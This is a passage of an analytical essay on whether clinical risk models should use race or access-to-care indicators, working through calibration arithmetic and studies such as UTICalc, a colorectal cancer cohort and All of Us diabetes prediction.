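Without an indicator, the model predicts the overall rate of 8% for everyone. The expected count is then 80 events in each group, but 60 occur in A and 100 in B, so the E/O ratios are 1.33 and 0.80. With the indicator, the model predicts 6% in A and 10% in B, and both ratios become 1. The difference of 4 percentage points again equals β₂π₂, which is 10 points multiplied by 0.4.

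Yet nobody's real risk is 6% or 10%. Exposed members of A have a risk of 14% but a prediction of 6%, and unexposed members of B have a risk of 4% but a prediction of 10%. The indicator makes predictions worse by 2 points for these 600 people and better by 2 points for the other 1,400, so it helps on average.

Adding the measured exposure to the model corrects both kinds of error. The model then predicts the real risk for all four rows, and the indicator's weight falls to zero because the groups don't differ in risk once exposure is accounted for. Adding the exposure reduces the average squared error by 0.0024, six times the 0.0004 reduction from adding the indicator.

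### Better predictions whatever the cause

The economist Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that a doctor who wants the best outcome for patients should use any easily observed characteristic that helps to predict illness. The doctor gives patients who look alike the treatment that is best for them on average. Knowing another characteristic, such as race, lets the doctor divide these patients into groups and choose a treatment for each. The doctor can still treat the groups the same way, so the added information cannot lower the best achievable average outcome, and it raises that outcome whenever the best treatment differs between groups.

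The same holds in the exposure example if doctors treat anyone with a risk of 7.5% or more, the threshold for blood pressure drugs. Without the indicator, they treat all 2,000 people, and the net benefit equals about 11 correctly treated cases. With the indicator, they treat only group B, and the net benefit rises to about 27, even though they miss the 200 exposed members of A. If they could measure the exposure, the net benefit would be about 56.

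Vyas and colleagues urged doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies a race term. Manski replies that risk assessment needs association, not causation, so a model can use race without explaining why the groups differ. He points to the US National Cancer Institute's breast cancer calculator, which includes whether a woman's mother, sisters or daughters have had cancer. Relatives share both genes and surroundings, and the calculator can use family history without separating their effects. Manski also accepts that better measurements can make a characteristic unnecessary, and suggests that knowing patients' DNA and environment might make race irrelevant.

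The argument assumes that the doctor's probabilities are accurate for the patients being treated, which Manski notes is the usual assumption in medical economics. That is reasonable for patients like those who supplied the data, provided the group is large enough to estimate its risk well. (Manski also draws ethical conclusions about race-free medicine, which raise separate questions.)

### A weight is not the effect of membership

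An indicator can improve predictions without being evidence of a biological difference. Its weight is the product β₂π₂, and many pairs of values give the same product. A weight of 4 points could come from an exposure that adds 10 points and is 40 percentage points more common in B. It could also come from a gene variant that adds 40 points and is 10 percentage points more common in B, or from worse treatment that adds 4 points and affects everyone in B and nobody in A. Data on X, G and Y alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In the exposure example, changing a patient's recorded group would change the prediction by 4 points but would not change the patient's actual risk.

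Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, used records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States to predict complications such as severe maternal morbidity, which includes blood transfusion and emergency removal of the womb. The models estimate a separate contribution to risk for each value of each feature, after accounting for the others. Hispanic patients had a higher contribution than non-Hispanic patients, but patients whose ethnicity was missing from the record had the lowest. A missing entry cannot itself lower a patient's risk, so it must stand in for something else, and Bosschieter and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The contributions for race deserve the same caution. The severe morbidity model included 48 other features, among them insurance type and a measure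 of local economic distress, but it could still lack the ones that race stands in for.

### When the missing cause changes

Suppose a second hospital has the same numbers of people, but 40% of each group is exposed. The real rate is now 8% in both groups. A model with the indicator from the first hospital still predicts 6% for members of A and 10% for members of B, so its E/O ratios are 0.75 and 1.25. Without the indicator, the model predicts 8% for everyone, which is right on average for both groups. If patients are treated when their predicted risk is at least 7.5%, the indicator cuts net benefit from about 11 correctly treated cases to about 5. A model that includes the exposure is exactly right at both hospitals, because the effect of the exposure has not changed.

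Manski's argument is still valid here, but its premise is false because 6% and 10% are no longer the groups' real probabilities. The right weight at any hospital is 10 points multiplied by the local difference in exposure, and the hospital can calculate that weight only by measuring the exposure or counting the events there.

Time can have the same effect as distance. If a clean-up reduced exposure in B from 60% to 20%, the group's real risk would fall from 10% to 6%. A model with the old indicator would still predict 10%, giving an E/O ratio of 1.67.

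Removing the indicator still does not make a model safe to use at another hospital. In the example with age, the weight of 2.5 per decade includes 0.5 that comes from the exposure. At a hospital where exposure does not rise with age, the right weight is 2. Any feature can stand in for a missing cause, and its weight can become wrong when that cause changes.

The new hospital can detect a wrong constant by checking the E/O ratio in each group, if the group has enough events. By the rule of thumb for the precision of a group's event rate, it takes about 77 events to distinguish a ratio of 1.25 from 1, or almost 1,000 patients from the group at a risk of 8%. The breast cancer registries had 192 advanced cancers among Black women. Most single hospitals would have far fewer, so without a pooled sample they could not check the constant they rely on.

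### Fitting the term and then averaging it out

Some analysts want to use the group term when fitting the model but not when making predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to do this. The analyst fits a model with every feature, including the group, then makes each prediction by averaging over the groups instead of using the person's own. Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed people to decide who gets help finding a job.

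The formulas used in insurance show how this differs from simply leaving the group out. Let μ(x, d) be the average outcome for people with features x in group d. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out that a model without the group implicitly calculates:

Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

It weights each group's risk by the probability that someone with features x belongs to that group, so it infers membership from the other features. Averaging out replaces P(d | x) with one set of weights for everybody, usually each group's share of the population:

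Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Adding postcode to the exposure example shows the difference. Suppose 70% of B and 30% of A live in the north of a city, and that within each group northerners and southerners are equally likely to be exposed.

| Model | Prediction in the north | Prediction in the south | E/O in A | E/O in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 8.8% | 7.2% | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| Postcode and group | A 6%, B 10% | A 6%, B 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
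| Postcode and group, group averaged out | 8% | 8% | 1.33 | 0.80 |

A model that uses only postcode assigns all northerners a higher risk because most of them belong to B, even though northerners from A are at no higher risk than anyone else in A. Averaging out group membership prevents this, because postcode then gets a weight of zero if it doesn't predict risk among people in the same group. If postcode did predict exposure within groups, it would keep that part of its weight, so features can still stand in for the missing cause but not for the group.

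Averaging out makes the predictions less accurate. In the table, it removes the little that postcode had contributed, and group B's E/O ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.80. Pope and Sydnor find that their method keeps more predictive accuracy than banning every feature that correlates with the protected trait, but no version of it brings the E/O ratio in B to 1. The lost accuracy may be acceptable when the goal is to set insurance premiums without penalising a group. It is harder to defend when the prediction is used to decide who gets a drug, because the patients in B are undertreated again.

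Averaging can also make the predicted total number of events wrong. Suppose everyone has a risk of 5% except northerners in B, whose risk is 15%. The method predicts 150 events among the 2,000 people, but 170 occur. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* allows other averaging weights for this reason. Here, counting B as 70% of the population instead of 50% would raise the prediction to 170.

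None of this matters if risk does not differ between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives such an example, in which prices are the same with and without the protected characteristic.

Bosschieter and colleagues suggest a clinical version for their pregnancy models. They would include race and ethnicity in training, look at what the models have learned, and then, if needed, set the contributions of race and ethnicity to zero before doctors use the models. This has roughly the same effect as averaging if those contributions average zero across patients. In a regression with a yes/no indicator, however, deleting the term gives everyone the estimate for non-members, which in the exposure example would be 6% when 8% of people have the event.

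### A urinary infection calculator without race

A third approach is to find out what race stands in for and measure that. The best-known attempt is UTICalc, an online calculator that estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes its history. Children this young cannot produce a urine sample on request, so doctors often have to collect one with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The calculator recommends a catheter when the probability is 2% or more.

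The original version was a logistic regression on five yes/no features: age under 12 months, sex and circumcision, fever above 39°C, the absence of another source of fever, and whether the child was Black. *Development and Validation of a Calculator for Estimating the Probability* (2018) reports training it on 1,686 children at one Pittsburgh hospital and testing it on 384 others. Compared with the American Academy of Pediatrics algorithm, it reduced testing by 8.1% and missed no infections, while the algorithm missed three. A 2020 update kept the race term but added an alert when race had decided the recommendation.

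*Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) then tested whether the association with race was real. Pooling 11 studies, it found that the odds of a urinary infection were 2.44 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, whose results agreed closely, the odds were 4.84 times as high. The researchers nevertheless replaced race with two other features, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting 48 hours or more, to create version 3. *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) later tested version 3 on 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals. The table shows its performance at the 2% threshold.

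| Version | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with race | Pittsburgh | about 95% | 35% | 0.81 |
| 3, without race | Pittsburgh, training | 96% | 35% | 0.80 |
| 3, without race | Pittsburgh, validation | 97% | 32% | 0.84 |
| 3, without race | Canada | 96% | 34% | 0.84 |

By these measures, removing race did not worsen the calculator's performance, but version 3 overpredicts in Canada. Kinlin and colleagues found an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.84 (an E/O ratio of 1.19), which means that fewer infections occurred than the calculator predicted, although they describe it as underprediction. Doctors there using their own judgement missed 2 infections with 1,157 tests, whereas the calculator's 2% rule would have missed 4 with about 1,720.

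None of these figures shows that race had been standing in for the two new features. If it had, the features would account for the difference in risk between the groups, and race would get a weight near zero if added back. The formula β₂π₂ makes this look unlikely. Only 5% of the Canadian children had had a previous infection. Even if that multiplied a child's risk by five, and only non-Black children had had one, it would raise the average risk of non-Black children by about a quarter. The review found that their odds were 2.4 to 4.8 times those of Black children. Duration of fever could add little, since 4.6% of the Canadian children with longer fevers had an infection, compared with 4.0% of the others. The frequencies in Pittsburgh may differ, but probably not by enough to close the gap. More likely, the new features recovered the accuracy lost by dropping race without explaining the difference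 between the groups.

If so, version 3 gives Black children estimates that are too high relative to those of other children. The changes in its recommendations fit this. In the Pittsburgh test data, Anderson and colleagues found that switching from version 1 to version 3 added a catheter recommendation for 27 of the 112 Black children and removed it for 7. Among the 180 non-Black children, the switch added a recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35. About a quarter of all recommendations changed, although the share of children recommended for a catheter only fell from 59% to 56%.

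The switch narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black and non-Black children from 44 to 14 percentage points, but these estimates are very rough, with standard deviations of 34 and 19 points. A gap in sensitivity does not prove that version 1 was wrong about Black children. If their risk really is lower, correct estimates will put more of them below the threshold, including some who are infected. Anderson and colleagues also assigned a value to each possible outcome and found almost the same average, about 0.950, for the two versions. However, they based those values on bills for emergency visits, catheters and antibiotics, which leave out a child's discomfort and the kidney scarring that a missed infection can cause. *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model* (Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran, 2024) describes three more versions of the calculator,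 built earlier to improve racial fairness, which could not improve every measure of fairness at once.

The size of the difference between the groups is also unclear outside the reviewed studies. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* covers 734,730 patients at children's hospitals. Among those who had a urine test, 2.4% of Black children and 3.3% of White children had a urinary infection, so the odds were only about 1.4 times as high for White children. But doctors tested 23% of Black children and 32% of White children, and the children they tested may differ from those they did not. Kinlin and colleagues report no results by race, so the largest test of version 3 does not show whether it is calibrated for Black children.

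Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) ran this check for diabetes in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using survey data on about 18,000 American adults. They first predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% of Asian patients had diabetes, while white patients with a predicted risk of 2% had a rate just under 1.5%. Predictions were still miscalibrated by race and ethnicity after they added ten more features, including waist circumference, family history, income, health insurance and whether the patient could reliably afford food. Adding race and ethnicity to age and body mass index largely corrected the predictions. The ten features do not capture whatever race stands in for here, and until someone measures it, a model without race will keep underestimating the risk of Asian patients.

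## When a risk factor is recorded less reliably for one group

A model can include the right risk factor and still predict risk inaccurately if the records of that factor contain more errors for one group. Errors make the recorded factor less predictive, so it should have less weight in the group with more errors. A model that uses a single weight for everyone has the wrong weight for both groups.

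### Noisy measurements

Suppose risk rises in proportion to a person's usual systolic blood pressure, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. A doctor takes one reading, which differs from the usual pressure by chance. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, set out what such errors do to a linear regression. The fitted weight equals the true weight multiplied by:

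variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 in group A, the factor is 225/(225 + 100), or 0.69. If hurried staff take the readings in group B, and the errors there have a standard deviation of 15, the factor is 0.5. A reading 30 points above average suggests a usual pressure about 21 points above average in group A but 15 in group B.

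If the groups are the same size and have the same average pressure, a model with one weight uses a factor of about 0.58 and treats the reading as 17 points above average in both. It underestimates risk for people in A with high readings and overestimates it for people in B with high readings. The errors reverse for low readings. They cancel within each group, so the average prediction is right in both. A group indicator would therefore get a weight of zero, and correcting the errors requires an interaction term between group and pressure instead.

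Khani and Liang's main result is that errors can bias a model's predictions even when they are equally large in both groups. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but the average pressure is 120 in A and 140 in B. A regression on noisy readings pulls every estimate towards the overall average of 130, so it effectively underestimates pressure in B by an average of 2.4 points and overestimates it in A by the same amount. Adding a group indicator corrects both averages because the model then pulls each estimate towards the person's own group average.

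A drawback of the correction is that two people with the same usual pressure, one from each group, get predictions that differ on average by the equivalent of 6 points. If the groups' average pressures later became equal, the model without the indicator would immediately stop being biased towards either group, but the model with it would keep the 6-point gap until someone refitted it.

### Missed family histories

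This formula assumes that errors are random and average zero. Errors in a yes/no feature work differently, because the only possible errors are omitting a family history that exists or recording one that doesn't.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people. In each group, 10% have a family history of a cancer, which raises their risk of that cancer from 1% to 3%. The records contain 90% of these histories in group A, 40% in group B, and no false ones in either.

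| Group | Recorded history | People | With a real history | Events | Real risk | Predicted with one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 900 | 900 | 27 | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| A | No | 9,100 | 100 | 93 | 1.02% | 1.07% |
| B | Yes | 400 | 400 | 12 | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| B | No | 9,600 | 600 | 108 | 1.13% | 1.07% |

A recorded family history means the same in both groups, because every recorded history is real. A blank is weaker evidence of no family history in B, where 600 of the 9,600 people with blanks have an affected relative. The model with one weight therefore underpredicts slightly in B (an E/O ratio of 0.96) and overpredicts slightly in A (1.04).

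Adding only a group indicator would make both ratios 1, but it would raise the estimates of everyone in B, including the 400 whose estimates were already right. The predicted risk for those 400 would rise to about 3.2%, and the predicted risk for people in A with a recorded history would fall to 2.9%. An interaction term removes the increase for people in B with a recorded history, so all four predictions are exact only when the model includes both terms.

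The differences are small, however. A recorded family history multiplies risk by 2.9 in A and by 2.7 in B, although B's records miss more than half of all family histories. If they missed nearly all of them, a recorded history would still multiply risk by 2.5. Most people have no family history, so even when many histories are missed, the average risk of people with none recorded changes very little.

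### The colorectal cancer study

Zink and colleagues tested the idea on the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited adults in twelve states, mainly at community health centres. Their 77,836 participants were aged 40 to 74 and had never had colorectal cancer. About 69% were Black and the rest White. Participants reported in a survey whether their parents and full siblings had had cancer, and which type, or answered "don't know".

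Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of colorectal cancer and 7.2% did not know, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants had a slightly higher rate of colorectal cancer over the next ten years, 1.5% against 1.3%. Zink and colleagues took this as a sign that family history was less reliable for Black participants.

They then measured how well a reported family history predicted cancer. After adjustment for age, it multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants (confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38) but by 0.98 among Black participants (0.72 to 1.29), for whom it apparently had no predictive value.

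The researchers built two models using the features of the US National Institutes of Health's colorectal cancer calculator, including age, sex, earlier screening, smoking and diet. In the race-unaware model, family history had an odds ratio of 1.26, or 26% higher odds, for everyone. The race-aware model added an indicator for Black participants and its interaction with family history. In this model, the odds ratio for family history was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The indicator raised the odds by 38% for Black participants without a reported family history, compared with similar White participants.

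On the half of the data held out for testing, adding race raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants, from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants, and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. All of these AUCs are low, and the gains are tiny. The changes in the level of predicted risk mattered more. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups, and Black participants' share of the top half of predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants had about 72% of the cancers, so 66.1% was too low and 74.4% is close to what accurate predictions would give.

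Most of that shift must come from the indicator, since the interaction affects only the 5.9% of Black participants who reported a family history. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds captured by the indicator to several causes, including differences in screening, access to care and environment, which the model omits. Missed family histories could explain only a little of the 38%. If 8.4% of Black participants actually had a family history, the same share that White participants reported, the unreported histories would raise the odds for those without a reported history by about 2%.

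### How robust the interaction is

*Race Corrections in Clinical Models* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2023), an early version of the study, repeated the analysis in several ways. It counted colorectal cancer at any time after enrolment, not just within ten years. The first two columns of numbers in the table come from separate age-adjusted models for each group, and the interaction comes from the race-aware model.

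| Analysis | Effect of family history, White | Effect of family history, Black | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within ten years | 1.74 | 0.98 | 0.56 (0.37–0.87) |
| Cancer at any time | 1.75 | 1.09 | 0.62 (0.42–0.90) |
| Cancers from follow-up surveys only | 1.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 (0.28–0.82) |
| Cancers from state registries only | 1.72 | 1.16 | 0.65 (0.42–1.03) |
| Model of time until diagnosis | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 (0.39–0.87) |
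| "Don't know" counted as "yes" | 1.69 | 1.16 | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| "Don't know" as its own category | 1.79 | 1.11 | 0.61 (0.42–0.90) |

The interaction is below 1 in every row. It is weaker when the cancers come from registries, which do not depend on participants' own reports, and the interval then just includes 1. In the final paper, the result also held after the researchers added education, income and health insurance to the model.

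These checks make it unlikely that the interaction comes from one choice of method, but they do not show that reporting errors caused it. The study had only participants' own answers about their relatives, so it could not measure how often those answers were wrong.

### Missed histories explain little of the gap

Zink and colleagues conclude that underreporting among Black participants is "an important and robust contributor" to their results. The arithmetic makes this doubtful, at least if underreporting means missed histories.

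Suppose that White participants reported family history perfectly, and that Black participants had the same true rate of family history, 8.4%, and the same true odds ratio, 1.80. If only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, their odds ratio would fall to about 1.76. If they had reported almost none of their histories, it would still be about 1.69. For missed histories alone to reduce it to 1.02, about 96% of Black participants would need to have a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer.

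The main analysis coded "don't know" as "no", which counts some people with affected relatives as having no family history. This doesn't explain the gap either, because giving "don't know" its own category moved the interaction only from 0.62 to 0.61.

False reports do much more damage. In the example with groups A and B, suppose that B's records also wrongly show a family history for 5% of the people who don't have one. That adds 450 false histories to the 400 real ones on record, and the risk ratio in B falls from 2.7 to 1.7. Even a small error rate matters because so many people have no family history.

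Such errors are common in other data. *Developing Family Healthware, a Family History Screening Tool* cites two comparisons of people's reports of heart disease in their families with the relatives' own accounts. Between 7% and 9% of people without a family history reported one. Reports of cancer can both miss cases and include false ones. In *Adaptation and pilot implementation of a hereditary cancer risk-assessment tool*, 52% of 339 primary care patients who had genetic counselling reported breast cancer in a parent, sibling or child, and the counsellors recorded it for 50%, but the two sources agreed for only 67% of patients. Some women in *Colorectal cancer ascertainment through cancer registries, hospital episode statistics, and self-reporting* mistook their own benign polyps for cancer, so people may make the same mistake about a relative's.

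Even so, false reports alone could explain the result only if they were very common. Under the same assumptions as before, about nine in ten of the family histories that Black participants reported would have to be false to give an odds ratio of 1.02, and half would have to be false to give 1.34, the upper end of its confidence interval. False reports would also have to be much less common among White participants, which nobody has shown.

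Part of the gap could come from measuring the effect of family history as a ratio. Black participants without a reported history had 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants. If a family history adds the same amount of risk in both groups, it raises the higher starting risk by a smaller proportion. The odds ratio among Black participants would then be about 1.58 even if everyone reported their history accurately. If, in addition, 30% of the histories Black participants reported were false, it would be about 1.37.

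Chance could account for much of the remaining difference between the groups. By a rough calculation, each group had only about 45 cancers among people with a reported family history. The odds ratio of 1.80 for White participants has an interval of 1.29 to 2.47, so the true value could be much closer to the estimate for Black participants.

### A study that found the opposite

Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues (2017), in *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer*, followed 75,999 American women in the Women's Health Initiative, a study of health after menopause. A family history of colorectal cancer raised the rate of the disease by 80% among Black women and 31% among White women, after adjustment for age and recent colonoscopy. Only 21 of the Black women with a family history developed the cancer, and the researchers did not test whether the two effects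 differed. Dividing the relative rate for Black women (1.80) by the one for White women (1.31) gives a ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.3. That interval is compatible with equal effects, but not with the ratio of 0.56 that Zink and colleagues found.

Better reporting of family history might explain the disagreement. Among women who did not develop the cancer, 13.9% of Black women and 15.2% of White women reported a family history, a much smaller relative gap than in the southern cohort. The researchers also excluded women with missing answers, and about 96% of participants had health insurance. But the two cohorts differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether better reporting was the reason.

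### From a survey to a doctor's records

The cause of the interaction may not matter for prediction. If a reported family history is a weaker sign of risk among Black patients, a model that gives it less weight will be more accurate for them on average. This holds only while the recording errors stay the same, and the errors in a survey are unlikely to match those in a clinic. Everyone in the southern cohort answered the same questions, whereas a blank in a clinic record may mean that nobody asked.

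Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two health systems. At the University of Utah, 42.8% of White patients and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on record. At NYU Langone in New York, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. Because the gap was much wider in Utah, an interaction between race and family history that is right for one system could be wrong for the other. In both systems, English speakers were about twice as likely as Spanish speakers to have a family history of cancer on record, and women were more likely than men. An indicator for Black patients would not correct these differences.

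Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, found that the effect of ethnicity could reverse between the same two systems. They studied a program that uses recorded family history to flag patients for genetic evaluation for hereditary cancer. Among patients with some cancer in the family on record, Hispanic patients were 17% more likely than White patients to meet its criteria in Utah and 19% less likely in New York, after adjustment for other characteristics.

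The interaction also disadvantages Black patients whose family history is certain. Judging by the odds ratios, switching to the race-aware model raises the estimated odds for Black participants without a reported history by about 9%, but lowers them for Black participants with one by about 10%. If a Black patient's mother definitely had colorectal cancer, the model barely raises the patient's estimated risk, because it gives her family history the average weight of all such reports from Black participants. Anna Zink told Madhusoodanan, in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, that race adjustment might not be needed for a patient who is certain of a family history, or where the data are known to be good.

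Recording how certain an answer is would address the problem more directly. The early version of the study does this in a simple way by making "don't know" its own category in the race-unaware model. People who gave that answer had 26% higher odds of cancer than people who answered "no" (interval 4% to 53%). A model can use that answer without data on anyone's race. This approach would not catch confident but wrong answers, which only a check against relatives' medical records could reveal. A later draft, *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2023), recommends better data collection in addition to race terms or in place of them.

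## Indicators of access to care

An indicator for race can partly correct for unreliable records, but it doesn't show why they are unreliable. One cause is poor access to care, which a model can include as its own indicator. Doctors record diagnoses and test results when patients come in, so people who put off visits or can't afford them have thinner records. A model that adds up recorded conditions gives these patients a low predicted risk, as if they were healthy.

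Emily Getzen and Qi Long tested this by simulating missing entries in real patients' records to represent different levels of access. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they report that models trained on the incomplete records predicted poorly for patients with lower access. They add that, besides missed visits, records may be incomplete because people with poor access go to several clinics, none of which has their whole record, or because the clinics that serve them lack the money for electronic records.

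Race is only a rough guide to who has trouble getting care. In All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, 61% of Black participants and 50% of White participants reported delaying care or having trouble affording it. But White participants made up about 65% of the people reporting these problems and Black participants about 12%, so an indicator for Black patients would miss nearly nine in ten of these people.

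Indicators of access are harder to use in practice than race because US health systems routinely record race but rarely record access. Access can also change from year to year, so a patient's recorded answer can go out of date.

### Missing diagnoses

All of Us links participants' survey answers to their medical records, so the two can be compared. Zink and colleagues did this in a 2024 preprint, later published as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2026). The preprint covers 134,513 participants who answered questions about their access to care over the previous 12 months. The standard-care group is the 62,454 people who reported no problems. The cost-constrained group is the 57,654 who had trouble affording care, and the delayed-care group is the 46,582 who had delayed it. About 32,000 people are in both of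 the last two groups.

Participants also reported whether they had ever had each of 37 conditions. For each condition, the researchers calculated the share of people reporting it whose medical record did not mention it. This share was significantly higher among people with low access than among people with standard care for 29 of the 37 conditions. For hypertension it was 47% with low access and 41% with standard care, and for depression it was 64% and 60%.

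Records lacked an average of 2.0 diagnoses for people with low access and 1.7 for people with standard care, so the gap between the groups is modest next to the number of diagnoses missing for everyone. Part of the gap arises because people with low access had more conditions to miss. After adjustment for age, they reported higher rates of 14 of the 15 most common conditions. In a regression that compared the same conditions across groups, low access lowered the chance that a reported condition appeared in the record by only 1 percentage point, or 2 points when the search covered only the past year. The regression did not adjust for age, and the low-access groups were 8 to 12 years younger on average, so age may explain some of this small difference.

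### A diabetes model that found fewer cases

The researchers then used a subset of the original sample, 52,046 people, to build a model that predicted whether a person with no record of type 2 diabetes would get one within two years. The features came from the previous two years of records and included diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, numbers of procedures and medications, age, gender, race and ethnicity. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty did best, with an AUC of 0.754. They classified people as high or low risk using the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

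| Group | People | Average age | Diabetes recorded within two years | Approximate cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 23,705 | 58.3 | 0.6% | 140 | 66.4% |
| Delayed care | 18,626 | 45.4 | 0.7% | 130 | 57.0% |
| Cost-constrained care | 22,822 | 49.9 | 0.7% | 160 | 58.2% |

The model found about two thirds of the new cases among people with standard care and fewer than three in five in the two low-access groups. The AUC was also lower in the low-access groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

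The gap in sensitivity is less certain than the preprint suggests. Its confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either way, but sensitivity is calculated only from people who develop diabetes. With about 130 cases, the usual formula for a percentage gives an interval of roughly 8 points either way. The interval for the difference between standard and delayed care would run from about −2 to 21 points, so chance could have produced the 9.4-point gap.

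### Two repairs

As one attempted repair, the researchers added an indicator for standard care. This did not change the AUC in any group, but sensitivity and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose slightly for people who had delayed care.

The other approach was to add participants' self-reported conditions. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, or about 18 more cases found out of 160. Balanced accuracy also rose in both low-access groups, and the gaps between them and the standard-care group shrank greatly or disappeared. The AUC rose, but not significantly.

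Part of this gain may come from identifying existing diabetes rather than predicting new cases. The preprint describes adding all 37 self-reported conditions, including type 2 diabetes. The analysis excluded people whose records showed diabetes, but not people who said they had it. Someone diagnosed at another clinic would count as a new case when the diagnosis first appeared in a participating clinic's record, and the model could use the patient's earlier answer to identify that case. Finding such patients is useful, but it is easier than predicting who will develop diabetes.

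Patients' reports can also be wrong. *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data* (Crull, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of about 34,000 people with their records from seven US health systems. Of the people whose record showed diabetes, 73.5% reported it, compared with 32.8% for anaemia. Records can be much less complete than patients' answers, however. While 97.4% of participants reported a COVID-19 vaccination, the records showed one for only 48.4%, because many people got the vaccine somewhere else. Self-reports are therefore most useful for conditions that patients know by name and for events that happen outside their usual health system.

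### Why the indicator did so little

After adjustment for age, about 27% of people with standard care and 32% of people with low access reported hypertension. If medical records miss 41% and 47% of these cases, respectively, and contain no false ones, then 13% of standard-care patients with no recorded hypertension actually have it, compared with 18% of low-access patients. If hypertension doubles the risk of diabetes, then among otherwise similar patients with no recorded hypertension, the average diabetes risk is only about 4% higher for those with low access than for those with standard care.

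An indicator can add that 4%, but only for everyone with low access. Patients' own answers show which 18% have hypertension, so the model can double the predicted risk for them and leave it unchanged for the other 82%. This correction is much larger for the patients who need it and, unlike a constant, can change how the model ranks people within the group.

The sensitivity results also indicate that most of the gap, if it is real, comes from worse ranking. If the model had only given low-access patients estimates that were too low, it would have missed more cases but also raised fewer false alarms. On a typical curve for a model with an AUC of 0.754, a 9.4-point loss in sensitivity comes with a gain of about 8 points in specificity. Balanced accuracy was 3.6 points lower for delayed care than for standard care, which implies that specificity rose by only about 2 points.

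Recorded diabetes rates also differed little between the groups, so there was little to correct. Diabetes appeared in the records of 0.7% of people in the low-access groups and 0.6% of people with standard care, a difference of about 0.15 on the log-odds scale. On the same typical curve, adding 0.15 to everyone who had delayed care would raise sensitivity from 57% to about 63% and lower specificity by about 5 points. Balanced accuracy would rise by about half a point, consistent with the small gain observed.

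Equal rates do not prove equal risk, however. The low-access groups were 8 to 13 years younger, and younger people usually have less diabetes, so their risk was probably higher than in standard-care patients of the same age. The model's other features, such as obesity and high blood sugar, may have captured the difference. The preprint does not report E/O ratios by access group, which would show whether they did. Underdiagnosis could also have kept the recorded rate too low among people who delay care.

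The lasso penalty may also have weakened the indicator. If the rounded rates are exact, a model that ignored access and had no other useful features would predict about a dozen too many cases in the standard-care group. A penalty larger than that gap would remove the indicator. The preprint does not report the penalty or the indicator's weight, so it is unclear how much the penalty affected it.

Models that adjust for patients' risk when comparing hospitals show a similar result. *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* found that adding those three factors left the AUC at 0.84 for deaths in hospital and 0.64 for readmission within seven days, and barely changed calibration across all patients. But an indicator mainly affects calibration within its group, and a homeless patient's predicted risk could change a lot without changing the overall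 figures.

### Insurance type

Hospitals could ask patients about access directly, and US quality programmes already push them to ask about related social needs. The answers may not be enough on their own. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* tested models that predict which adults in an emergency department would need help with social needs in the next 30 days. Models that used only the screening questions did slightly better than chance, perhaps because so many people reported a need. Models that used several sources of data from the records did better, but still not well.

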